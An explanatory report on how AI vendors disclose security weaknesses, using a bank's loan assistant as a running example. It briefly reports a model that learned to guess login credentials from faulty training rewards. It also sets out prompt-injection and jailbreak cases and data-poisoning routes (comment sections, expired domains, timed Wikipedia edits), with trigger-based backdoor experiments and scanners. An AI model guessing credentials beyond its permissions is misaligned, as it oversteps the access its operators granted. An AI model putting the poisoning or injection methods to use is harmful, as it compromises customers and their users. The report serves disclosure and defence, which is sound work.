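# How AI vendors disclose security risks and vulnerabilities to customers and the public

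## What is a security weakness in an AI system, and who needs to hear about it?

AI vendors are companies that develop AI models and products and supply them to others. Security disclosure means telling the organisations that buy these products, the public, other vendors and governments what the vendor knows about how attackers can break or misuse them. Vendors also need to hear from outsiders, who find many of the weaknesses. The vocabulary and procedures come from ordinary software, where vendors and researchers have worked on the same problem since the late 1980s, but they only partly fit AI systems.

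### The parties

A customer is an organisation that uses a vendor's model or product in its own work or services. For example, a bank might want an assistant to read payslips, property surveys and company accounts for its loan officers. The bank pays a vendor for access to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's servers, rather than training its own. It then writes instructions that tell the model what to look for and connects it to the bank's document store. The loan officers are the end users. The borrowers don't use the assistant, but it processes their documents and its mistakes affect them.

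Outside researchers are the academics, security firms and hobbyists who look for weaknesses in products they did not build. When a researcher cannot reach a vendor, or when several vendors share a weakness, a coordinating body can manage communication between researchers and vendors. One of the oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments write rules and guidance, and some now test models themselves. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a research team that works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis to find vulnerabilities in their systems.

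One organisation can hold several of these roles. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the example of a cloud provider that is both the vendor and the deployer (whoever has to put a fix in place). The vendor of a hosted model also holds both roles.

### Vulnerabilities, flaws, hazards and incidents

CERT/CC defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A policy here is any rule about who may see or do what. If text hidden in a PDF from one borrower can make a bank's AI assistant reveal another borrower's file, the assistant has a vulnerability.

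Many problems in AI systems arise without an attacker. An AI assistant might misread handwritten income figures and consistently err on the low side for one group of applicants. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that nobody had a structured process for reporting such problems, and proposed one modelled on the process for software vulnerabilities. "Flaw" has since become the wider term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source tool for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The term covers all vulnerabilities, as well as problems like the misread income figures that are not vulnerabilities.

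Incidents and hazards differ in whether harm has happened yet. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

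People use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that includes near misses, which fit more naturally under the OECD's definition of a hazard. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but note that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. They avoid the difficulty in their reporting form by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

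Whether anyone reads a report can depend on what the problem is called. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Vendors most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorisation and the theft of models, and most often ruled out jailbreaks and hallucinations (fluent but false output). This reflects a disagreement about whether AI vulnerabilities are new. One view is that they are, because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data. Another is that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. The second view suits a customer such as a bank, which cares only that a file leaked, but the engineer who has to repair the system can less easily ignore the mechanism.

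### Four kinds of attack

The standard reference for attacks on AI is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose latest version is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Four of its entries matter most for disclosure.

*Prompt injection* works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. An attacker who can add text to the material can therefore insert instructions, and the model may follow them against its user's interest. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which a malicious message leads an email assistant to forward private mail to the attacker. A loan applicant might try hiding white text on a white page to tell the bank's assistant to rate the application as low risk.

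In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and finds an input that gets the model to produce what its vendor trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker plants data in a model's training set to change how the model behaves. This may create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

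*Model extraction* is a form of theft in which an attacker sends a model carefully built queries and works out some of its architecture or parameters from the answers. Researchers have used queries alone to recover part of the internal structure of commercial language models.

These attacks harm different people, so different people need to hear about them. Extraction mainly harms the vendor. A jailbreak may endanger members of the public who have never used the product. Prompt injection and poisoning tend to harm the customer and its users, who can take precautions only if they know of the risk.

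### Four routes for information

The first route runs from vendor to customer, through documentation, security notices and answers to direct questions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its US counterpart CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries argued for it in 2023 in the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Organisations that build on someone else's AI component typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge its risks, so the supplier should reduce those risks where it can. Where it cannot, it should tell those further down the supply chain what risks they and their users are accepting, and advise them on using the component securely.

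Outsiders who find a weakness need a way to report it to the vendor, but Piao and colleagues found no disclosure channel at 36% of the 264 vendors they studied. Vendors inform the public through published test results and advisories, which are notices that describe a weakness, who is affected and what to do.

Vendors can also inform one another and governments. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments can also inform vendors. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. Under certain conditions, they allowed an attacker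 to take remote control of a session and impersonate the user.

Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw affecting five vendors has to report it five times.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

If a researcher publishes a software flaw immediately, attackers can exploit it before users can protect themselves, but if the researcher tells only the vendor, the vendor may do nothing. The software industry's answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which many people call responsible disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately first, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the arrangement a hard-won compromise after a long struggle between researchers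 and vendors. The researcher agrees to a period of secrecy, called an embargo, and the vendor gives up the power to suppress the finding.

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made file lets an attacker run code through a popular PDF reader.

1. Report. The researcher writes to the vendor, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. If the vendor has no contact address, or if other PDF readers share the fault, the researcher can go to a coordinator.
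2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report. CERT/CC does not count this as a phase of its own, though its guide offers separate advice on unresponsive vendors and on parties who stop replying midway.
3. Confirmation. The vendor's analysts check that the fault is real and rank it against others awaiting attention. Some reports lack the detail to reproduce anything, and some describe problems the vendor already knows about.
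4. Fix. Engineers write and test a patch or, failing that, a workaround. The researcher may check that it works.
5. Advisory. The vendor drafts a notice that lists the affected versions and the remedy, often with a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that lets everyone in the industry refer to the same vulnerability.
6. Publication. Vendor and researcher release the details at an agreed time, and customers install the patch.

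CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that each participant keeps asking: "What actions should I take in response to this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The case closes when no further action is needed and nobody else needs to know.

### Where AI departs from ordinary software

Confirming a reported weakness is the first step that causes difficulty. A faulty conventional program will usually fail on the same file every time, but a language model's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined conventional software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent, worked about half the time. A vendor therefore learns very little from trying a reported prompt once and getting a refusal, whether before or after a fix. There may also be no faulty line of code to find. Georgetown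 University's CSET, a policy research centre, points out that these models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify precisely, even when they are easy to exploit.

Some weaknesses have no complete fix. Prompt injection is often compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that this separation can't be enforced in language models, because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The same post, from December 2025, says prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result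 for jailbreaks: if a model has any probability at all of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, writing that vendors can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. They dispute Google's position that such fixes need long-term effort across several disciplines, noting that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The two positions are compatible, because a vendor can fix a known jailbreak within days and still expect another. The AI Security Institute found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass, as reported in UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

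Coordinated disclosure uses a fix as the signal to publish, and CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without one can give attackers the advantage. But a vendor that waits for a complete fix to prompt injection may wait forever, while its customers build products that read untrusted documents. The vendor can still usefully describe the risk that remains after its safeguards and ways to limit the damage.

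AI weaknesses also differ in scale, because a single model may underlie thousands of products and a weakness in the model can reach all of them. Vendors told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Some attacks also work across different vendors' models, which is why *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

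When a hosted model needs a fix, the vendor installs it. OpenAI dealt with the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day, far faster than most organisations patch their own computers. But a hosted model can also change without the customer's action or knowledge. The bank may test its assistant on several hundred old loan files, approve it, and find a month later that the underlying model processes them differently. The NCSC guidelines recommend that vendors treat major updates as new versions and help customers evaluate them, for example by offering early access and letting customers stay on a specific version.

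Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have the opposite problem. The vendor can release a corrected model and urge people to switch, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines or fix the variants that others have made by training the old version further.

### The bank's question

Before the assistant goes live, the bank's security team writes to the vendor to ask whether someone could have poisoned the model's training data, what the vendor has done to check, and whether the vendor will tell the bank if it discovers a problem next year.

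The team can test for some risks without help. For prompt injection, it can hide instructions in sample loan files and see what the assistant does. Poisoning is much harder to test for, because a backdoor has a visible effect only when its trigger appears, and the bank does not know what the trigger would be. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning can survive a vendor's safety training, and that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters in the way they can often audit open-source code. With a hosted model, the bank cannot see the parameters or the training data, so it has to rely on the vendor's answer.

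## What can a vendor know and say about data poisoning?

A vendor can seldom answer the bank's question about poisoning with a yes or a no. Unlike the bank, it can inspect the training data, but nobody can read all of its billions of pages. An honest answer depends on where poisoned data might have entered, what records the vendor kept and how well the available tests work.

### Where poisoned data gets in

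In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. An attacker can poison this text by writing documents that pair a trigger with some unwanted behaviour and putting them on pages that a crawler is likely to visit. The crawler copies the pages, other software strips out menus and code, and filters discard whatever looks like spam. The vendor trains the model on the remaining text, and if that includes the attacker's documents, the model learns the pairing.

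An attacker doesn't need a website to poison training data, because comments on other people's sites can end up in it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated poisoned comments, without posting on any live site, and ran the pages through an openly published filtering pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Poisoned advertisements would not reach the training data this way, because the crawler does not save their text.

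The vendor then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of example conversations, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outside contractors often supply these examples, and an attacker could try to become one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that such an attacker would need to poison few examples. The training set in its experiments held 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the model give harmful answers more than 90% of the time when a trigger phrase was used. A customer that fine-tunes its own copy of a model could be attacked in a similar way through its own data.

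Many vendors also train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. An attacker who controls some raters' accounts can pick the worse answer whenever the trigger appears and rate honestly otherwise. The US NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, therefore tells organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as training data.

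Many products search a document store at run time and pass the results to the model along with the user's question, so anyone who can add a document to the store can influence the answer. People often call this poisoning too, but the model itself has not changed. It is closer to prompt injection, and deleting the document removes the problem. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks of this sort assume access to a part of the system that the general public can't reach. That isn't true of the bank, because borrowers supply much of what is in its store. The bank is also better placed than its vendor to check those files.

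### Damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse, either in general or on one subject. The vendor has a fair chance of noticing this because the model does badly on ordinary tests. Subtler poisoning biases the model's opinions. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and the models then favoured the praised companies. This bias appears without a trigger, so anyone who thinks to ask about those companies can measure it.

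A backdoored version of the bank's assistant, by contrast, might assess ten thousand loan files correctly and then rate an applicant low risk because the file contains a particular reference number. The NSA guidance suggests that a slow decline in accuracy usually means the input data has changed, while an abrupt one may mean an attack. This rule helps detect poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy, but not a backdoor like this one.

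### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was possible in practice. They studied ten datasets, mostly of captioned images, whose maintainers published lists of web addresses instead of the images because of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wanted the images had to download them from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names had expired and were for sale, and whoever bought one could serve any picture to later downloaders. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

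Researchers bought six expired domains for each image dataset they studied, served no images from them and counted the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the datasets. To test whether poisoning a small share of the images would affect a model, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M. A thousand poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the set, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

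The second attack Carlini and colleagues described targeted Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it will reach a given page. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the published copy even if volunteers revert it minutes later. The researchers used public edit records, without editing anything themselves, to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They conceded that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower.

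The researchers then followed the usual coordinated disclosure process, treating dataset maintainers as the vendors. They contacted every maintainer and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, so downloaders can discard images that no longer match. Six of the datasets added hashes, and the researchers built a hash check into the most popular download tool. They advised Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, or to hold each copy back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data, and found none.

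The repair was only partial. Three large datasets (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came out after the paper's first version, and none had hashes. Two older datasets had included hashes before the study, but nearly all the scripts people used to download them ignored the hashes. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, because websites had resized or otherwise altered the rest. The NSA repeated the advice on hashes and on the order in which Wikipedia is copied in its May 2025 guidance, which suggests that it still considered the problem unresolved.

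### The 250-document experiment

An attacker who can get data into a training set still needs enough of it there to change the model. Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training set, which assumes that larger training sets take more poisoned data to compromise. This was reassuring, because even 0.1% of a large training set is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

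The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random points. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

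Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output. The output was visibly garbled once perplexity rose by 50.

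One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the training data is easy to work out:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens.
- The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000.
- The smallest trained on 600 million × 20 = 12 billion tokens. The poisoned share was 0.0035%, or about one token in 29,000.

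The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked about equally well. This undercuts a recommendation in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Mixing more clean data in with the poison made little difference, but in a related test, clean training after the last poisoned document slowly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German.

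The experiment has limits. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, none of the 72 models went through the fine-tuning that a commercial model receives, and leading commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. In explaining why it had published, Anthropic also argued that attackers' main difficulty is getting their pages into a training set at all. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, getting 250 documents in would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, about 6,500 of which would have comments. Someone with automated posting software could feasibly do this.

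### More harmful behaviour, and later training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied two of the open questions: whether poisoned web pages could produce a dangerous action, and whether the backdoor would survive the rest of training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model for three more rounds on clean data to turn it into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The attacker's goal was to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

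In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, like a forum answer or a software update note, worked far better than imitation conversations. The prose documents are also harder to filter out.

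This result and the 250-document finding do not together show that a few hundred web pages can hijack a commercial agent. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate. When they cut the number to 2,500, with the rare-string trigger, success fell from 20% to 1.4% in a single run. A dangerous backdoor that survives later training seems to need many more poisoned documents than one that only produces gibberish and doesn't have to survive it, though no one has yet measured how many more.

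Studies disagree on how well poisoning survives later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept the backdoor better. Success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, who tested tilted opinions, found that larger models kept less of the effect. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a round of clean preference training switched off a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning constantly affects how a model compares things, but rarely how it responds to one odd file path. Whatever the reason, a vendor can't offer its safety training as proof that no backdoor survived.

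### What filters and records can do

Vendors already filter web text, but the filters are designed mainly for quality, not to catch attackers. Graf and colleagues found that filters passed poisoned comments at nearly the same rate as genuine ones (5.5% against 7.2%). They suggest treating user comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

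An attacker can get past even a good filter by planting more poisoned documents. If 250 are enough for an attack and the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker can plant 25,000. According to the NSA guidance, nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering web-scale data, and filtering is "a best-effort endeavor". Under the guidance, developers should describe their filters and, ideally, supply test results showing how well they work.

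A hash shows only whether a file has changed since someone recorded the hash. Checking hashes would stop the expired-domain attack, but it would not catch a page that was already poisoned when the crawler first visited. Most of the web also has no trusted earlier version to compare with.

A provenance record logs where each item of training data came from and when the vendor collected it. It doesn't detect problems by itself either, but it becomes useful when someone reports one. The NSA guidance recommends a signed log that lets staff add entries but not change existing ones.

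### Scanning a finished model

A vendor can also examine the trained model. From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on finding hidden backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other, trigger inversion, searches backwards for an input that would set off the backdoor. It did better in the programme's contests but takes a lot of computing.

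Both approaches raised false alarms, partly because clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look much like planted triggers. Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, as does confirming that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues judged the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs to search.

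Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published less than two weeks later, was more hopeful. It describes a scanner that exploits models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting a model with the special markers of its chat format can make it repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the model's parameters and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

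Later work has tested those limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, an output that varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the researchers sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

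Methods that analyze only a model's parameters have also improved. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, they still held traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first.

The bank can only send the model prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs only that access and works by repeatedly feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six backdoored models, the best result was 10 triggers in 142 rounds, and for one model the best was a single trigger in 192. Clean models produced only two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. A hit with this method deserves serious attention, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the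 model is clean.

Ordinary behavioural tests are weaker still. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. If the bank checks 10,000 answers and finds no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar inputs is below about 3 in 10,000. But if none of those inputs contained the trigger, the result puts no limit on the failure rate when the trigger is present.

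A vendor can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled tests, detectors trained on a model's internal activity identified almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act, without being given the trigger. An attacker who knows about such a detector might be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

### A web address is reported as poisoned

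Suppose a researcher writes to the bank's vendor in September 2026 to report that a site offering free accounting templates had been hacked. From 3 March to 20 May, one of the site's pages contained hidden text that paired an odd invoice code with instructions to approve a payment. The site's owner has since cleaned the page.

If the vendor kept a log of web addresses and collection dates, an engineer can search it for the page in minutes. The vendor's answer depends on what the engineer finds.

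| Log entry for the page | What the vendor can conclude |
|---|---|
| None | The crawler did not collect this page. A copy on another site could still be in the data. |
| Collected on 14 February only | The vendor has the version from before the hack, if the researcher's dates are right. |
| Collected on 2 April, removed by a filter | The poisoned text reached the vendor but not the model. |
| Collected on 2 April, used in training | The model trained on poisoned text, and the vendor needs to find out whether it had any effect. |

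In the last case the vendor can do more. It can search the rest of its data for the invoice code, since an attacker would probably have used many pages. If it also recorded which datasets went into which models, it can list the products affected. Because the vendor now knows the trigger, staff can easily test the model by putting the code into a few hundred sample documents and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it. A clean result covers only this trigger and the behaviour the staff looked for.

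A vendor that didn't keep a log can't reconstruct one. If it visits the page in September, it sees the cleaned version, and if it downloads the data again, it gets a different dataset, for the reason Carlini and colleagues gave in 2023. A vendor that kept the text but not the addresses can search for the invoice code, but only if the researcher knows the code and no later processing rewrote the passage. A vendor that bought the data from a supplier, or built on another company's model, depends on records kept by companies earlier in the supply chain. If none of these options works, the vendor can only tell the bank that it doesn't know. For this reason, developers should record the address and the date under the UK's Code of Practice on AI security.

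### What the vendor can tell the bank

The NSA guidance says that developers of foundation models should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A vendor can keep this promise because it is limited to known compromises. No current method supports the broader claim that a model is free of poisoning.

A vendor can say how it collected and checked its data. For example, it could say that it collected its web data between two stated dates, logged the address, date and hash of every page, removed user comments, and checked the results against every poisoned source reported to it. An auditor could verify each part of that statement.

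A vendor can also say what it tested, if it gives enough detail for the bank to judge the result. "We scanned for backdoors and found none" is of little use without the name of the method, the version of the model and some idea of what the method misses. The vendor can estimate what the method misses by planting known backdoors in copies of the model and counting how many the scanner finds. It might report, for example, that the scanner caught 45 of 50 triggers that were fixed phrases but only 6 of 50 that were based on a topic.

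Finally, the vendor can say that it cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has reported and no test has found. This is uncomfortable to admit in writing, but the bank can act on it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because that works whatever the trigger is. The bank could let its assistant summarise loan files and suggest a rating, but require a loan officer to approve anything that moves money.

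## What do AI vendors tell customers now, in public and on request?

The vendor that receives the bank's question about poisoning has probably already published a long report on its model, as most large AI vendors do for each major model. Vendors share other documents only with customers who ask, and often require a signed confidentiality agreement first. The public reports mostly describe how the model behaves, while the private documents mostly describe how the company protects its computers and manages its staff. Poisoned training data isn't the main subject of either.

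### System cards

A system card is a vendor's public report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for one model, in more than 200 pages. Fable 5.1, the general release, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for organisations Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and covers similar topics, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and whether the model deceives its users.

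These reports are largely the vendors' own work. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 tests in-house, though outside groups also took part. The cards can still contain unflattering detail. Anthropic disclosed that some of the simulated computer tasks it used in training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that the guessing spread to other tasks. The effect resembles poisoning, though nobody attacked the model, because bad training material taught it something its developers didn't want. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs, but Fable 5.1 had already trained on them.

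System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A bank that approved its assistant based on a September card needs to check which version it is using now.

### Training data and poisoning

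Anthropic describes its training data in one paragraph. It used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It removed duplicates and sorted the data with classifiers. Its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows websites' instructions about which pages not to crawl and does not access password-protected pages. Anthropic also says it conducts "due diligence" on the data, but does not explain in that paragraph what this involves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newer card, found no meaningful differences in the description of training data.

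This is of little use to the bank. Staying out of password-protected pages doesn't prevent attacks through public comment sections, where Graf and colleagues simulated theirs. The only date given is the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the training data could include the accounting-template page that was hacked from March to May. A separate paragraph covers the pay and wellbeing of the contractors who rate the model's answers, but not how Anthropic would notice one who rated dishonestly to plant a backdoor. The card's table of contents has no heading for data poisoning, although Anthropic helped run the 250-document experiment.

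The GPT-6 Astra card has about one page on the model's data and training. OpenAI has also published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires and which gives the types and quantities of data used. The summary confirms that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which matters because a fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from its parent. But a single summary covers GPT-6 Astra and all its later releases, so customers can't use it to see what data a particular update added. The EU's template also requires only the most heavily scraped web domains to be listed, so a small site like the one with the accounting templates might never appear.

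Google's model cards for earlier Gemini models described the training data in similarly broad categories, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video.

Customers can also use a model through a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models alongside Amazon's own. Its security documents cover the servers, networks and staff that deliver the models. But Amazon didn't train Claude, so a bank that uses Claude through Amazon still depends on Anthropic for information about the training data.

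Developers that publish a model's parameters don't have to publish anything else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, two major open-weight developers, as "quite opaque", though it finds that open developers tend to disclose more than closed ones. Customers of an open-weight model can still run a backdoor scanner on the parameters themselves, instead of asking the vendor whether anyone has, though these scanners have limits.

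### Measured rates of prompt injection

Vendors disclose much more about prompt injection, partly because they can test for it. Anthropic reports how often an attacker got Fable 5.1 to follow an injected instruction in several settings. It tested safeguards including "probes", which check material for likely injections before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocked dangerous actions.

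| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
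| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% of attempts |

The two counts in each cell matter for different attackers. With safeguards on, the stronger coding attacker failed on about seven attempts in eight, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure should worry the bank if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while a borrower who submits one loan application faces odds closer to the first.

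Gray Swan, the security company that built both coding attackers, trained them on the same scenarios it used for the test, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. Anthropic calls this a stress test rather than a forecast. The browser test is easier for the model in one respect, because its attacks were developed against an older Claude model and then reused.

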